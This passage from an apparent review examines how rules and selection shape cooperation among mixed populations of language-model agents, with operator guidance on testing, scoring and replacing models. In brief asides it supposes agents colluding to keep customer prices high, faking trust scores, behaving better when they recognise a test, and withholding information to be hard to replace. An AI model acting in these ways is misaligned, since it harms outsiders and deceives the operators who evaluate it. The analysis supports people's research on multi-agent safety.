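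Contracts gave the highest average welfare before selection, 80%, and reached 100% after it. The models were good at writing contracts for simple games. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts ensured that contributing was at least as good for a player as keeping the money, whatever the others did. In the trust game, only Claude did this reliably, in 83% of cases.

A contract can also lower the more cooperative model's payoff. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points before selection, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have earned under full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. Claude's results varied widely between the three repeats, so a few very generous agreements may account for most of the loss.

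### What selection did under each rule

The next table puts the results together. The four games show average welfare before selection, as percentages of the cooperative optimum.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four | All four, after selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
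| Reputation, simple record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | Unknown |
| Reputation, full record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | Unknown |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

The best rule depends on the game. Repetition beat contracts in the trust game, but the ranking of the rules nearly reversed in the stag hunt, which the researchers ran as a check. There, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, so players only need to be confident that others will cooperate. Agents averaged 4.96 points out of 5 with the simple reputation record but 4.33 with contracts, which seem to have confused GPT-4o and Qwen.

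Selection raised welfare under the three rules where the researchers could calculate it, because it removed the models that still defected occasionally. GPT-4o's share of the population shrank without rules because it sometimes cooperated, and with rules because it sometimes defected. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's score by one point, so an agent that cooperates in half its games averages half a point less per game than a constant defector facing the same partners. Under the contract above, defecting lowers its score by one point, so the same agent averages half a point less than a constant cooperator.

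The size of this disadvantage appears in what GPT-4o and Qwen would earn against the population that selection leaves behind.

| Rule | Average agent in the final population | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | −34% | −6% |
| Repetition | 99% | 64% | 62% |
| Mediator | 100% | 25% | 61% |
| Contracts | 100% | 37% | 71% |

The models that did best under the rules, especially the two Gemini configurations, had almost always defected without those rules. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperating by their own payoff and hardly ever by the welfare of others. The rules therefore selected for models that respond well to incentives. If an operator dropped the contracts after such a takeover, the surviving models would probably go back to defecting.

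The figures after selection also show only where the process ends, not how long it takes. Each step multiplied a model's share by e^(0.1 × payoff) and then rescaled the shares to add up to 100%. With payoffs in points, a model half a point behind the leader loses half its share relative to the leader in about 14 steps. The simulation ran for 1,000 steps, whereas a company that reviews its models once a quarter takes four steps a year.

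### Why universal defection can persist

Tewolde and colleagues prove that under each of their rules, full cooperation can be an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its behaviour alone. For repetition and reputation, this requires a high enough chance of another round. But universal defection is also still an equilibrium under each rule. A single reciprocator among defectors earns 4 points a match, while the defectors earn 5 when they play each other. A lone delegator gets 1 point, like everybody else, and a contract that only one player signs never takes effect.

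The simulations began with equal shares of six configurations, most of which used the rules sensibly from the start. The simulations therefore did not test whether cooperation would arise among agents that ignore the rules. An operator who adds a rule to a population of habitual defectors may also have to introduce a group of agents that use it. In the repeated game above, that group would need to be more than a quarter of the population.

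### Letting agents choose their partners

Letting agents leave bad partners might deprive defectors of anyone to exploit, but only if switching partners carries a penalty or a record of defection follows the defector. Otherwise, a defector that finds a new cooperator every round earns 3 points per round, while two cooperators who stay together earn 2 each. If finding a new partner takes an idle round, the defector's average falls to 1.5, which is less than the cooperators earn.

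Experiments with language models have barely tested partner choice. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) let players end a match and move to a new opponent, but it did not examine this option in depth and used only six players, all small models, in two teams.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that agents would use the option to leave a partner. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups allocated points over ten rounds, and in one version they could move to a richer group for free. Members did not move on their own, but with the weaker models, many moved once the richer group invited them. Agents that stay in a group out of loyalty might also stay with a partner that exploits them, so an operator should test whether they leave before relying on this rule.

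An operator can also choose which agents interact. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* describes 50 GPT-4o agents whose strategies, written as prompts, evolved over 100 generations in networks with different structures. Cooperation persisted in all the networks, but its stability depended heavily on their structure.

Tewolde reports experiments that gave pairs of agents another kind of information, a score for how similar their decisions tend to be. Agents generally cooperated more when the score was higher. This pattern changed little even when the score came from arbitrary random data, so an unscrupulous agent could perhaps win trust with a fake score.

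### Copying whole groups

Whether cooperators win can depend as much on the replacement rule as on the game. Selection between groups can favour cooperators even when they lose within every group. Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) report in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* that such selection promotes prosocial prompts among language models.

In the six-player game of Huynh and colleagues, an owner who copies the best individual can end up with a different model from one who copies the best group. When the risk of loss is 90%, a lone Qwen player earns slightly more than its five Gemini partners, so copying the best individual favors Qwen. But their group averages only about 9.3 units per player, compared with 20.0 for a group of six Gemini players, so copying the best group favors Gemini.

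Copying whole groups can also protect a model that subsidizes its partners. Individual copying would remove a lone Grok player from a group with five Qwen players, because it earns less than they do. Group copying would keep the mixed group, because it averaged 12.7 units per player, compared with 2.2 for six Qwen players. Group copying would not favor a group just because its members give, since six Grok players averaged 2.6.

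Group copying requires groups that stay together long enough for their results to differ, and it discards good agents along with bad ones. A compromise is to consider both individual and group success. *When groups attract* (2026) compared imitation rules based on individual success, group success or both. The combined rule scored highest in a tournament averaged over six language models. The study also found that agents given an individual-oriented identity were the least likely to contribute to a public good. Telling agents that their owner ranks them individually could therefore reduce cooperation, so choosing a rule includes choosing how to describe the comparison to the agents.

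### Punishment and voted limits

When many agents share a resource, they can fine those who take too much. In the four-player public goods game with a pot that doubles, a lone free-rider earns 2.5 units and the contributors earn 1.5 each. If each of the three contributors spends 0.2 units to fine the free-rider 0.6, the free-rider ends up with 0.7 and the contributors with 1.3 each, so free-riding no longer gives an advantage.

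The weakness is that punishing also lowers the punisher's payoff. If one contributor leaves the fining to the other two, it keeps 1.5, while the other two and the free-rider each get 1.3. Selection then favours contributors who don't punish, and as they spread, free-riding becomes profitable again. An operator can avoid this by imposing the fines itself or by sharing the cost of imposing them among all agents.

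*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, by Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, combined punishment with voting in a simulated fishery. Agents chose how hard to fish, could give up some of their own payoff to punish others, saw how successful their peers were, and voted each round on a shared fishing norm. Nobody told them how their actions affected the fish stock. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when an agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

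Cooperation among simple rule-based agents declined quickly once the researchers switched off punishment in round 15. They did not repeat this test with language models, so the evidence that punishment sustains cooperation among those models is indirect.

The experiments on voting and imitation used three language models, each in a society of its own. The averages in the table cover societies that started out selfish, altruistic or mixed. The figure for societies with both voting and imitation is inferred from the published averages.

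| What agents could do | Average survival, in rounds |
| --- | --- |
| Neither vote nor learn from successful peers | 16.2 |
| Learn from successful peers only | 17.6 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Both | About 23 |

Voting helped more than imitation, and societies that only voted lasted longer on average than those that did both. The difference was especially clear in societies that started out selfish, which survived for 38 rounds with voting alone. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents in such societies copy peers who have gained from overfishing. Owners who copy the highest earner on a shared service could likewise end up copying someone who overuses it. Voting helped GPT-4o much less, and its societies lasted 17 rounds with voting, compared with 32 for the other two models.

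A limit can also be too strict. When fish were plentiful, some altruistic societies harvested so little that agents starved. Each society ran on one model, so the experiment did not test whether a less cooperative model would accept a limit that others voted for.

### Can rules replace cooperative dispositions?

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that rules alone are not enough, because the people who write them can't foresee every case. Suppose a shared service limits each AI assistant to ten requests a minute, but its operator can't predict how much capacity it will have. The limit wastes capacity on some days and permits overload on others. An assistant that cared about the other users could slow down when it noticed delays, even if no rule required it.

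They prove a general version of this point. Some rules must treat several situations alike even though the best joint action differs between them. If self-interested agents would not choose the best joint action in some of those situations, every such rule loses some welfare. These assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, and the theorem doesn't apply where the right outcome is observable and a contract can attach large enough payments to it. How much welfare is lost in practice is an empirical question.

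To measure it, the researchers extended the prisoner's dilemma so that each player also chose high or low effort, which was unobservable under any contract. They tested five models with no contract, with an unenforced written contract, and with a contract enforced by a program. The table gives the efficiency scores, where 100 means the agents always reached the best joint outcome.

| Contract | Told to maximize own payoff | No added goal | Told to maximize the group's payoff |
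| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 9 | 99.5 |
| Not enforced | 10 | 89 | 100 |
| Enforced | 39 | 87 | 99.9 |

Under enforced contracts, selfish agents cooperated 82% of the time but then skimped on effort. In a version without hidden effort, the gap between them and the prosocial agents fell from about 60 points to a statistically insignificant 16. This supports the claim that the remaining loss came from behavior that couldn't be observed under the contract.

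The middle column is less favourable to the argument. Agents without an added goal scored 87 with an enforced contract and 89 with an unenforced one, so contracts closed most of the gap unless agents were prompted to be selfish. The prosocial prompt was also an instruction to pursue the outcome that the score measures, in games where that outcome was easy to identify.

A second experiment, on a shared fishery, found problems with contracts that agents write for themselves. The agents often set catch limits far below what the stock could support. When an enforced contract was clearly inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds. Selfish agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds, although the program stopped them.

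The prosocial dispositions that Huang and colleagues model may not survive selection. Their prosocial agent maximizes its own payoff plus λ times the group's total. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 point and raises the total by 1, so the agent cooperates if λ is above 1. It cooperates whatever its partner does, so it earns one point less than a defector in any mixture of the two.

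Huang and colleagues estimated λ from the models' choices without a contract or a prosocial prompt. It was 4.1 or more for GPT-4o and near zero for the other four models. GPT-4o was the only clearly prosocial model in their study, and selection drove it out of CoopEval's population when there were no added rules. Selection also favoured selfish agents in the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated. They report that newer models tended to produce worse collective outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first.

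Huang and colleagues concede that a single defector can cause a collapse and out-earn the others. They suggest that agents inspect each other's code for a prosocial goal before working together. Agents could then see which partners have one and cooperate only with those.

A contract protects cooperative agents only in the behaviour it covers, so the outcome also depends on the agents' dispositions. Suppose high effort loses an agent 1 point, gains its partner 2 and can't be observed. Agents that put in less effort then earn 1 point more than the rest, so selection favours them even if every agent keeps the contract. An operator who writes all the prompts, and doesn't choose which agents to copy by their individual earnings, can use prosocial instructions to cover what the contract leaves out. On an open marketplace, where nobody controls the other agents' prompts, making more of the behaviour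 observable is safer.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

Rules that help agents cooperate can also help them collude. In CoopEval's traveler's dilemma, for example, the "cooperative" outcome is two sellers both charging the highest price. Contracts raised the sellers' welfare in that game from 6% to 71% of the optimum, and selection raised it to 100%. The payoffs leave out customers, who would pay more.

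Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can harm others, and Tewolde recommends asking who benefits and who is harmed. An operator following this advice would count a rule's effects on outsiders before adopting it. For example, agents that use contracts or mediators to keep prices high leave a written plan that an auditor can read, but repeated play can sustain the same prices with no agreement on record.

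### What each rule requires

Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each rule, listing its infrastructure requirements, guarantees, test results and known safety failures. The requirements often determine whether a rule can be used, since even one that works well in simulation is useless to an operator who can't observe or enforce what it depends on.

| Rule | What somebody must observe | What the operator must provide or enforce |
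| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated play | The partner's identity and past actions, visible to the agent | Lasting pairings with no known final round |
| Reputation | Each agent's actions towards others, and ideally the reasons for them | A shared record that an agent can't escape by changing its name |
| Mediator | Which agents have delegated | A trusted third party that can act for them and keeps to its published plan |
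| Contracts | The actions that trigger payments | Payments that agents can't avoid after signing |
| Partner choice | The partner's conduct, visible to the agent | Freedom to leave, and a cost or record that stops defectors from moving on freely |
| Copying whole groups | Each group's total result | Stable groups, and the power to replace all of a group's agents |
| Punishment with voted limits | How much each agent takes | Fines that reduce the offender's payoff, and a way to share their cost |
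| Prosocial instructions | The prompts, and behaviour that the other rules miss | Control over all agents' prompts, and no copying by individual earnings alone |

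## Choosing, replacing and monitoring models in a mixed deployment

A company that runs all the agents in a system can decide which models to admit, how to score them and when to replace them. In an open market, many owners make these decisions separately, and nobody sets a replacement rule for the whole population. The company first has to decide whether to use more than one model. Experiments with language models have tested parts of this decision and a few of the later ones. For the rest, the company has to infer what would work from payoff calculations or related experiments.

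### What a second model can add

Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, compared mixed and single-model groups allowed the same total number of model calls. The models wrote programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer memory. Each model repeatedly revised its programs and passed its best ones to the others. The researchers then pooled the results and kept the best program of each behavioural type, so a group scored well if it found many kinds of strong program.

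| Arrangement | Behavioural types found | Quality score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One instance of one model | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four instances of one model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

The mixed group's headline gain of 124% in the paper is relative to a single instance. Relative to four instances of one model, its quality score was 54% higher. These figures conflict with a caption in the paper, where the same-model group has the highest final score, so the mixed group's wider coverage is the more reliable finding. Programs from the mixed group also did better against programs written by people, but for three of the four models the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

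Mixing can also help when several agents answer the same question, because copies of one model tend to give the same answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure the overlap with a formula from survey statistics:

effective number of agents = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The correlation between agents' answers, ρ, is 0 if the answers are independent and 1 if they are identical. Copies of Qwen2.5-7B that debated hard multiple-choice questions had a correlation of about 0.85, so thirty of them were equivalent to only about 1.2 independent agents. Adding copies can never raise this effective number above 1/ρ. Of the changes the researchers tried, only mixing model families raised this limit.

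Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that mixing three small open models clearly improved accuracy. When up to 16 agents voted on answers, the best average accuracy was 65.5% with one model, 66.0% with one model under different personas, and 71.5% with a mixture of models. But the single-model figure is an average across the three models, so the comparison doesn't show that the mixture would beat the best of them, which is the one an operator would deploy.

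Choosing good models also matters more than choosing different ones. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) describes a method for picking three models out of eleven. The paper reports 71.9% accuracy for random teams, 74.7% for teams picked by individual accuracy, and 75.5% when the method also favoured models that make different mistakes.

Whether a mixed team helps depends on how the operator combines its answers. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared teams with a single strong model on 42 tasks. A mixed team won 81% of comparisons when a judge picked its best answer, 50% when the agents voted, and 18% when a model blended the answers into one. A team of identical models with a judge won 51%. The win rates fell by 53% to 67% when fully independent judges evaluated the answers, though the differences stayed in the same direction.

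Their explanation is that a mixed team's answers are often worse on average than those from copies of the best model, but the best answer in the mixed set is often better. Suppose the best model's answers average 80 points, the mixed team's answers average 70, and the best answer in each mixed set averages 90. A judge who picks from the mixed set at random averages 70, and a perfect judge averages 90. The judge therefore has to gain more than half of those 20 points before the mixed team beats copies of the best model.

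An operator should consider mixing models when several agents attempt the same task and a reliable judge can choose between their attempts (tested). The tested teams all worked towards a shared result, so their gains don't show how the models would share a scarce resource.

### One weak member or one shared fault

In the six-player game of Huynh and colleagues, a single Qwen player could make a group of otherwise reliable contributors fail. Most of these failures came from Qwen contributing nothing in the last round. Huynh and colleagues took the 323 failed mixed games that included Qwen and changed each of its zero contributions in that round to 2 units, leaving every other move as it was. In this recalculation, 92% of the games succeeded. An operator who finds such a pattern could collect the last contribution automatically instead of excluding the model (inferred).

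A generous member can cause a different problem, because its partners may leave the work to it. GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 20 units when playing with its own copies but 10.5 with five Grok players. Gemini and Claude also gave less than an equal share when playing with five Grok players. An operator who later removed the generous model would need to test whether the others returned to their earlier contributions.

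Using one model avoids these mismatches but exposes all agents to the same faults. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this "monoculture collapse" and adds that backup agents offer little protection if they fail on the same inputs. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses mathematics and illustrative numbers to argue that adding agents averages out their separate faults but not a fault in the model they share. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) raises the concern that shared errors in markets may also build up over time, because agents act on conditions that earlier errors have already changed.

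Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and any model has a 1% chance of a serious fault on a given day.

| Arrangement | Chance that all agents stop | Chance that exactly half stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model | 1% | 0% |
| Two models with independent faults, 50 agents each | 0.01% | 1.98% |

If half the agents can keep the service running, the second model reduces the risk of an outage from one day in 100 to one in 10,000. If every job needs an agent of each model, the risk nearly doubles, to 1.99%. A second model is therefore useful as a backup but adds risk when the work depends on every agent (inferred). Real models from different families may share faults, for example because their training data overlap, which would make the second model a less useful backup.

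For these reasons, the same company could use several model families to check a contract, where a judge picks the best review, but a single well-tested model for the agents that share a computing quota.

### Testing a candidate in every proportion

Before admitting a new model, an operator should test it with each model already deployed, in every proportion that could occur, to find failures. Huynh and colleagues tested pairs of models this way in groups of six. Testing one candidate against four deployed models in the same way takes 20 mixtures. With ten games per mixture at each of three risk levels, that is 600 games.

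Testing models in pairs still leaves out most possible groups. Five models can fill six seats in 210 combinations, of which only 55 contain one or two models. The omitted groups can matter because an unconditional cooperator can allow a defector to spread among reciprocators. The operator can start with the combinations that are most likely given the models' current shares, then add those in which the candidate is most common (inferred).

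Ten games are enough to reveal a frequent failure but not to rule out a rare one. If a group succeeds in all ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Thirty straight successes lower the limit to 10%, and 300 lower it to 1%.

Willis and colleagues similarly tested mixtures of instructions, combining each model's collective and selfish strategies in all proportions, in groups of 4 to 256, with 200 groups drawn for each mixture. In the public goods game, welfare collapsed in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini groups when the share of collective strategies fell to around 40%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite groups did reasonably well even with only selfish strategies. An operator who tested only the all-collective group would have missed this difference.

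Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for these tests. In Huynh and colleagues' study, three of the five models, when questioned separately, mostly identified which strategy earned more at each level of risk, but they contributed almost the same amount whatever the risk. Small changes in wording can also affect behavior. Grok's average contribution fell from 35.1 units to 20.6 under a reworded prompt with the same rules. The operator should test with the prompt it will deploy and repeat the tests when the prompt or model version changes (inferred).

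A supplier could cheat on a known test by training its model to cooperate in that game. Varying the game's partners, length and description makes this harder. These changes also help with any model that behaves better when it recognizes a test.

### Testing at the scale of deployment

A test with ten agents can mislead about how a thousand will behave. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (*PNAS*, August 2026). In each round, two randomly selected agents each chose one of two words. Both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and a run normally ended when the whole population used the same word.

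The experiments used 11 pairs of words and four models, and all agents in a population ran the same model. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that individual agents already had, or create one where they had none. For example, individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more came to favour "gay".

Population size also affected how predictable the result was. The table shows how often GPT-4o populations settled on "African" when the alternative was "White".

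| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Someone who tested with ten agents would expect the other outcome in more than a quarter of deployments, but it almost never happens with 1,000 agents. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so no single test size is safe for every case.

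Both players in the naming game want to match, so individual and group interests don't conflict. The game therefore shows that scale can change collective behaviour, but not that larger populations cooperate less. Willis and colleagues provide evidence from a social dilemma, a shared-resource game in which Gemini groups of four did well with any mixture of strategies, while groups of 64 reached only 50% of the possible welfare even when all the strategies were collective.

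Operators can sometimes test at full scale without paying for thousands of live agents. An agent in the naming game can have only 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word with each memory, then used those probabilities to simulate large populations. They checked the method against live models and found close agreement. An operator could do the same for a simple repeated decision, but not for agents with long and varied histories.

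### Choosing the score that decides replacement

An operator can score an agent by its own earnings, its lead over its partners, its group's earnings, or the estimated change in the group's total earnings when the agent replaces another model. The next table shows all four measures, calculated from the payoffs in Huynh et al. at a 90% risk of loss.

| Change of one seat in six | Agent's payoff | Lead over partners | Group average | Change in group total |
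| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen joins five Gemini players | 9.5 | +0.3 | 9.3 | −64.5 |
| Qwen joins five Claude players | 20.8 | +2.2 | 19.0 | About 0 |
| Grok joins five Qwen players | 8.8 | −4.7 | 12.7 | +63.1 |

Scoring a model by its lead over its partners favours Qwen when it ruins a Gemini group and penalises Grok when it rescues a Qwen group. This score rewards harming partners, as selection in very small populations does. Operators should not use it where agents depend on one another (inferred).

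An agent's own payoff is a better measure when the operator compares it across many groups, because Qwen then falls behind Gemini. An agent can still score better by shifting harm onto people outside the comparison. It can also raise its score by taking more just before a review, before the damage affects its own results.

A group score restrains an agent that gains by damaging its group, but it doesn't show which agent did the damage. Qwen gets the same score of 9.3 as its five Gemini partners, so an agent that contributes little can survive if the rest of its group contributes enough. Owners might also raise a weak agent's score by placing it in a strong group. Random assignment prevents this, but it loses the benefit of letting cooperators stay together.

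The change in the group's total when one model replaces another shows both the damage Qwen does and the help Grok gives. To measure it, the operator has to rotate models at random through comparable groups and choose a reference model to compare them with. An agent could raise its score by making itself hard to replace, for example by withholding information that its partners need. The operator should therefore let a replacement start with the same records and tools as the agent it replaces (inferred).

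There is little direct evidence about these choices. Huynh and colleagues report that in an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues, prompts selected by individual success collapsed into defection, while selection between groups kept them prosocial. This supports using group scores to choose prompts, which the experiment tested, but doesn't show how well they work for choosing between model families. Huynh and colleagues' own comparison of 6 and 30 agents changed both which agents met and which ones owners compared, so it did not test a change of score alone.

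Choosing models by any score can also change traits that the score doesn't measure. In the simulated market, for example, charging for tokens destroyed accuracy. An operator should keep measuring accuracy, restraint and harm to outsiders even when it replaces models based only on earnings (inferred).

### Setting limits on shares

Capping a model's share of the deployment limits the damage from a fault in that model, and setting a minimum share keeps a model available if selection would otherwise remove it. In one simulation by Tewolde and colleagues, selection eventually eliminated three of the six configurations that had started in equal numbers. No published experiment appears to have tested share limits with language models, so the following recommendations are all inferences.

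Limiting a model's share of the whole population may do little to protect groups that one member can ruin. If Qwen runs 10% of a large population and groups of six form at random, 47% of the groups contain at least one Qwen agent, and 11% contain two or more. A limit per group is more precise. Claude's groups coped with one Qwen player, so an operator could allow one in each of those groups and none in Gemini's.

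A mixed deployment should reserve a minimum share for a model that reciprocates, with a margin above that model's threshold. For the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a reserve of 15% would exceed both the 6% threshold and the 11% threshold that a one-point measurement error could produce.

Reserving a large share of the population for an unconditional cooperator can help a defector, because it guarantees the defector partners to exploit. Suppose the operator fixes that share at 30% and lets a reciprocator and the defector compete for the rest. The reciprocator then drives out the defector only if the defector starts below 31% of the population.

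Suppliers and owners could evade a maximum by offering the same model under two names, or by having an approved agent pass its work to a restricted one. The operator should count agents by their underlying weights and record which outside models they call. It should also count only active agents, because an owner could meet a minimum with agents that do no work.

### Deciding how quickly shares may move

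The harm from overuse often appears later than the benefit. If an assistant finishes more jobs for three months before the shared service starts to fail, owners who review monthly may switch to it at two reviews before they see the harm. The interval between reviews should be longer than the time the harm takes to affect the score (inferred).

A limit on each step also gives the operator time to notice problems. If a model can gain at most five percentage points a quarter, it needs at least nine quarters to grow from 5% to 50%, however large its advantage. The same limit can slow the spread of a better cooperator, and it would keep a harmful model in place longer if it applied to removals. It is therefore safer to expand a model's share slowly but remove a harmful model quickly (inferred).

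Quick removal can be abused, because a rival could provoke failures and have another model blamed. The operator should check the records of the whole group before removing a model. A supplier could also offer a cooperative model until it has a large share of the deployment and then release a less cooperative version, so each new version should be tested again at a small share.

### Calculating growth from the records

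Model B's odds against model A are B's share divided by A's. If B's fitness is always 1 + s times A's, these odds multiply by 1 + s in every period. A model that starts at 5% against a single rival has odds of 1 to 19 and reaches half the population when its odds are 1 to 1. The time this takes is:

periods = ln 19 / ln(1 + s)

| Advantage per period (s) | Periods from 5% to 20% | Periods from 5% to 50% |
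| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 79 | 149 |
| 5% | 32 | 60 |
| 10% | 16 | 31 |
| 20% | 9 | 16 |
| 50% | 4 | 7 |

A period is one round of copying or replacement. A model with a 10% advantage takes 31 weeks to reach half the population if owners review weekly, but almost eight years if they review quarterly. Because s depends on both what the agents earn and how strongly owners respond to those earnings, a model that earns 10% more may grow much more slowly than the 10% row shows.

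An operator can estimate s from its records by reversing the formula. Suppose B grows from 10 to 16 of a company's 200 agents in six quarters while A runs the rest. B's odds rise from 0.053 to 0.087, a factor of 1.65. The sixth root of 1.65 is 1.087, so s is about 8.7% a quarter. At that rate, B would need another 29 quarters to run half the agents.

The increase could also be chance. If each agent that changes model simply copies a random agent, the standard deviation of the number of B agents is roughly:

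√(2 × number of changes × x(1 − x))

Here x is B's starting share. With 20 changes a quarter, the standard deviation after six quarters is 3.4 agents, so an increase of six is only weak evidence of selection. In a company ten times as large with the same percentages, the increase would be 60 agents with a standard deviation of 11, which would be strong evidence.

For small shares or long periods, a simulation is more reliable than the square-root formula. The operator can replay the changes 1,000 times with randomly chosen models and count how often B grows at least as much as it did. Pilgrim and colleagues used a similar comparison. They replaced two agents a round in their neutral runs because the market runs had averaged 0.74 and 1.99 replacements a round, and too little turnover in the baseline would understate the effect of chance. They also treated each run, not each agent, as one observation,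 since agents that descend from the same prompt are not independent. An operator could likewise treat each department as one observation.

The advantage usually changes with the mix, so the operator should recalculate it every period and plot the logarithm of the odds. A constant advantage gives a straight line. An upward bend means the model gains more as it spreads, as a reciprocator does once it passes its threshold. A line that levels off suggests coexistence, which the payoffs predict for a minority of Qwen agents among Claude agents.

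The company can also use the forecast to decide when to act. Suppose s is 10%, the maximum share is 20%, and the company needs four periods to change its contracts. It should start when the model's share reaches about 15%, because four periods of growth in the odds will raise that share to the maximum (inferred).

### What to record besides shares

Cooperation can fall before any share changes, so an operator needs records of what the agents do and how their groups perform. The most useful are:

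- each group's result, with the models and versions in it;
- what each model contributed and took, including in the last round;
- what each agent did after a partner defected, and after its own defection;
- the round in which somebody first defected.

The operator should separate contributions that could still affect the result from those that could not. In games with five partners who never gave anything, Qwen contributed 12.1 units after the target was out of reach. With partners who always gave the maximum, Grok contributed 16.2 units after the group had reached the target. A total that included these units would make both models look helpful.

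How a model behaves after a partner defects shows whether it can protect itself and whether it can return to cooperation, but partners in a healthy group rarely defect. An operator needs to observe about 75 partner defections for each model to tell one that keeps cooperating 16% of the time after being exploited from one that does so 3% of the time, assuming a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the difference. If partners defect in one round out of 20, that takes about 1,500 rounds per model. Scripted partners that occasionally defect in a test environment would provide the evidence sooner (inferred).

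The round in which agents first defect can give early warning that cooperation is breaking down. In repeated games, people often cooperate at first and defect later, and they switch earlier as cooperation breaks down. *SODE* (2026) measures the round of first defection for language models in populations with and without a group of steadfast cooperators. An operator could watch for the average first defection moving from, say, round nine to round six while total cooperation still looks acceptable.

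Owners may learn to satisfy any measure that affects whether their agents survive. It is therefore sensible to keep some of these records out of the replacement score and use them only to decide when to investigate (inferred).

### Who can act in an open market

Hammond and colleagues' 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation treats selection pressure as one of seven risk factors. In an open market, no developer, buyer or regulator controls every model's share of the population, but each can change which models owners can choose from or what owners gain by choosing a particular model.

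Developers can test mixtures of models before release. Willis and colleagues describe their tests as inexpensive and suggest that developers also train models towards outcomes that benefit the group, or include collective welfare in the default prompt. They have not tested whether either change would alter which model spreads. A developer that makes its model more restrained may lose customers to one that doesn't, so restraint works best when the model reciprocates or the market's rules protect it.

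The operator of a shared service is often in a better position. It sees the traffic from all agents and loses money when the service fails. It could publish the average use by model and charge more during congestion, so that owners whose assistants take more also pay more (inferred). Owners could evade a limit by opening several accounts, and agents could misreport their model. Charging for actual use avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on identity.

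Willis and colleagues conclude that large groups will need reputation systems, communication or limits on what agents can do. Buyers can't provide these alone, but a large buyer can require suppliers to share results from mixed groups as a condition of purchase (inferred).

Insurers have reason to monitor the whole population of agents because one event can produce many claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that three providers hold 80% of the market, so a flaw in one of their models could quickly affect many businesses. Withdrawing a widely used model could also change many customers' risks at once. The paper treats harmful interactions between different firms' agents as a separate category. An insurer could charge less to firms that have a tested backup model (inferred). Premiums would discourage overuse only if firms were liable for harm to others, since their own losses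 may be small.

Regulators can require information that no single owner has. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns them that agents of different firms may converge on the same behaviour without any agreement, and that critical services may depend on a few providers. The paper claims that when people behave in correlated ways, by contrast, it is always intentional. That is too strong, since people can panic together without planning to, but competition law does struggle with harm that involves no agreement.

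Hammond and colleagues divide failures between agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. A regulator that looks only for collusion would miss a service overloaded because each assistant takes more for its own user. Large platforms could report each model's share, group results and major failures to the regulator, which could then see whether a model that was gaining share was harming the rest of the market (inferred).

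Requiring critical services to use several AI providers would reduce concentration and limit the damage from a shared fault, but it would also create more mixed groups of agents. A regulator should therefore ask for tests of the proposed mixture before making it compulsory (inferred).
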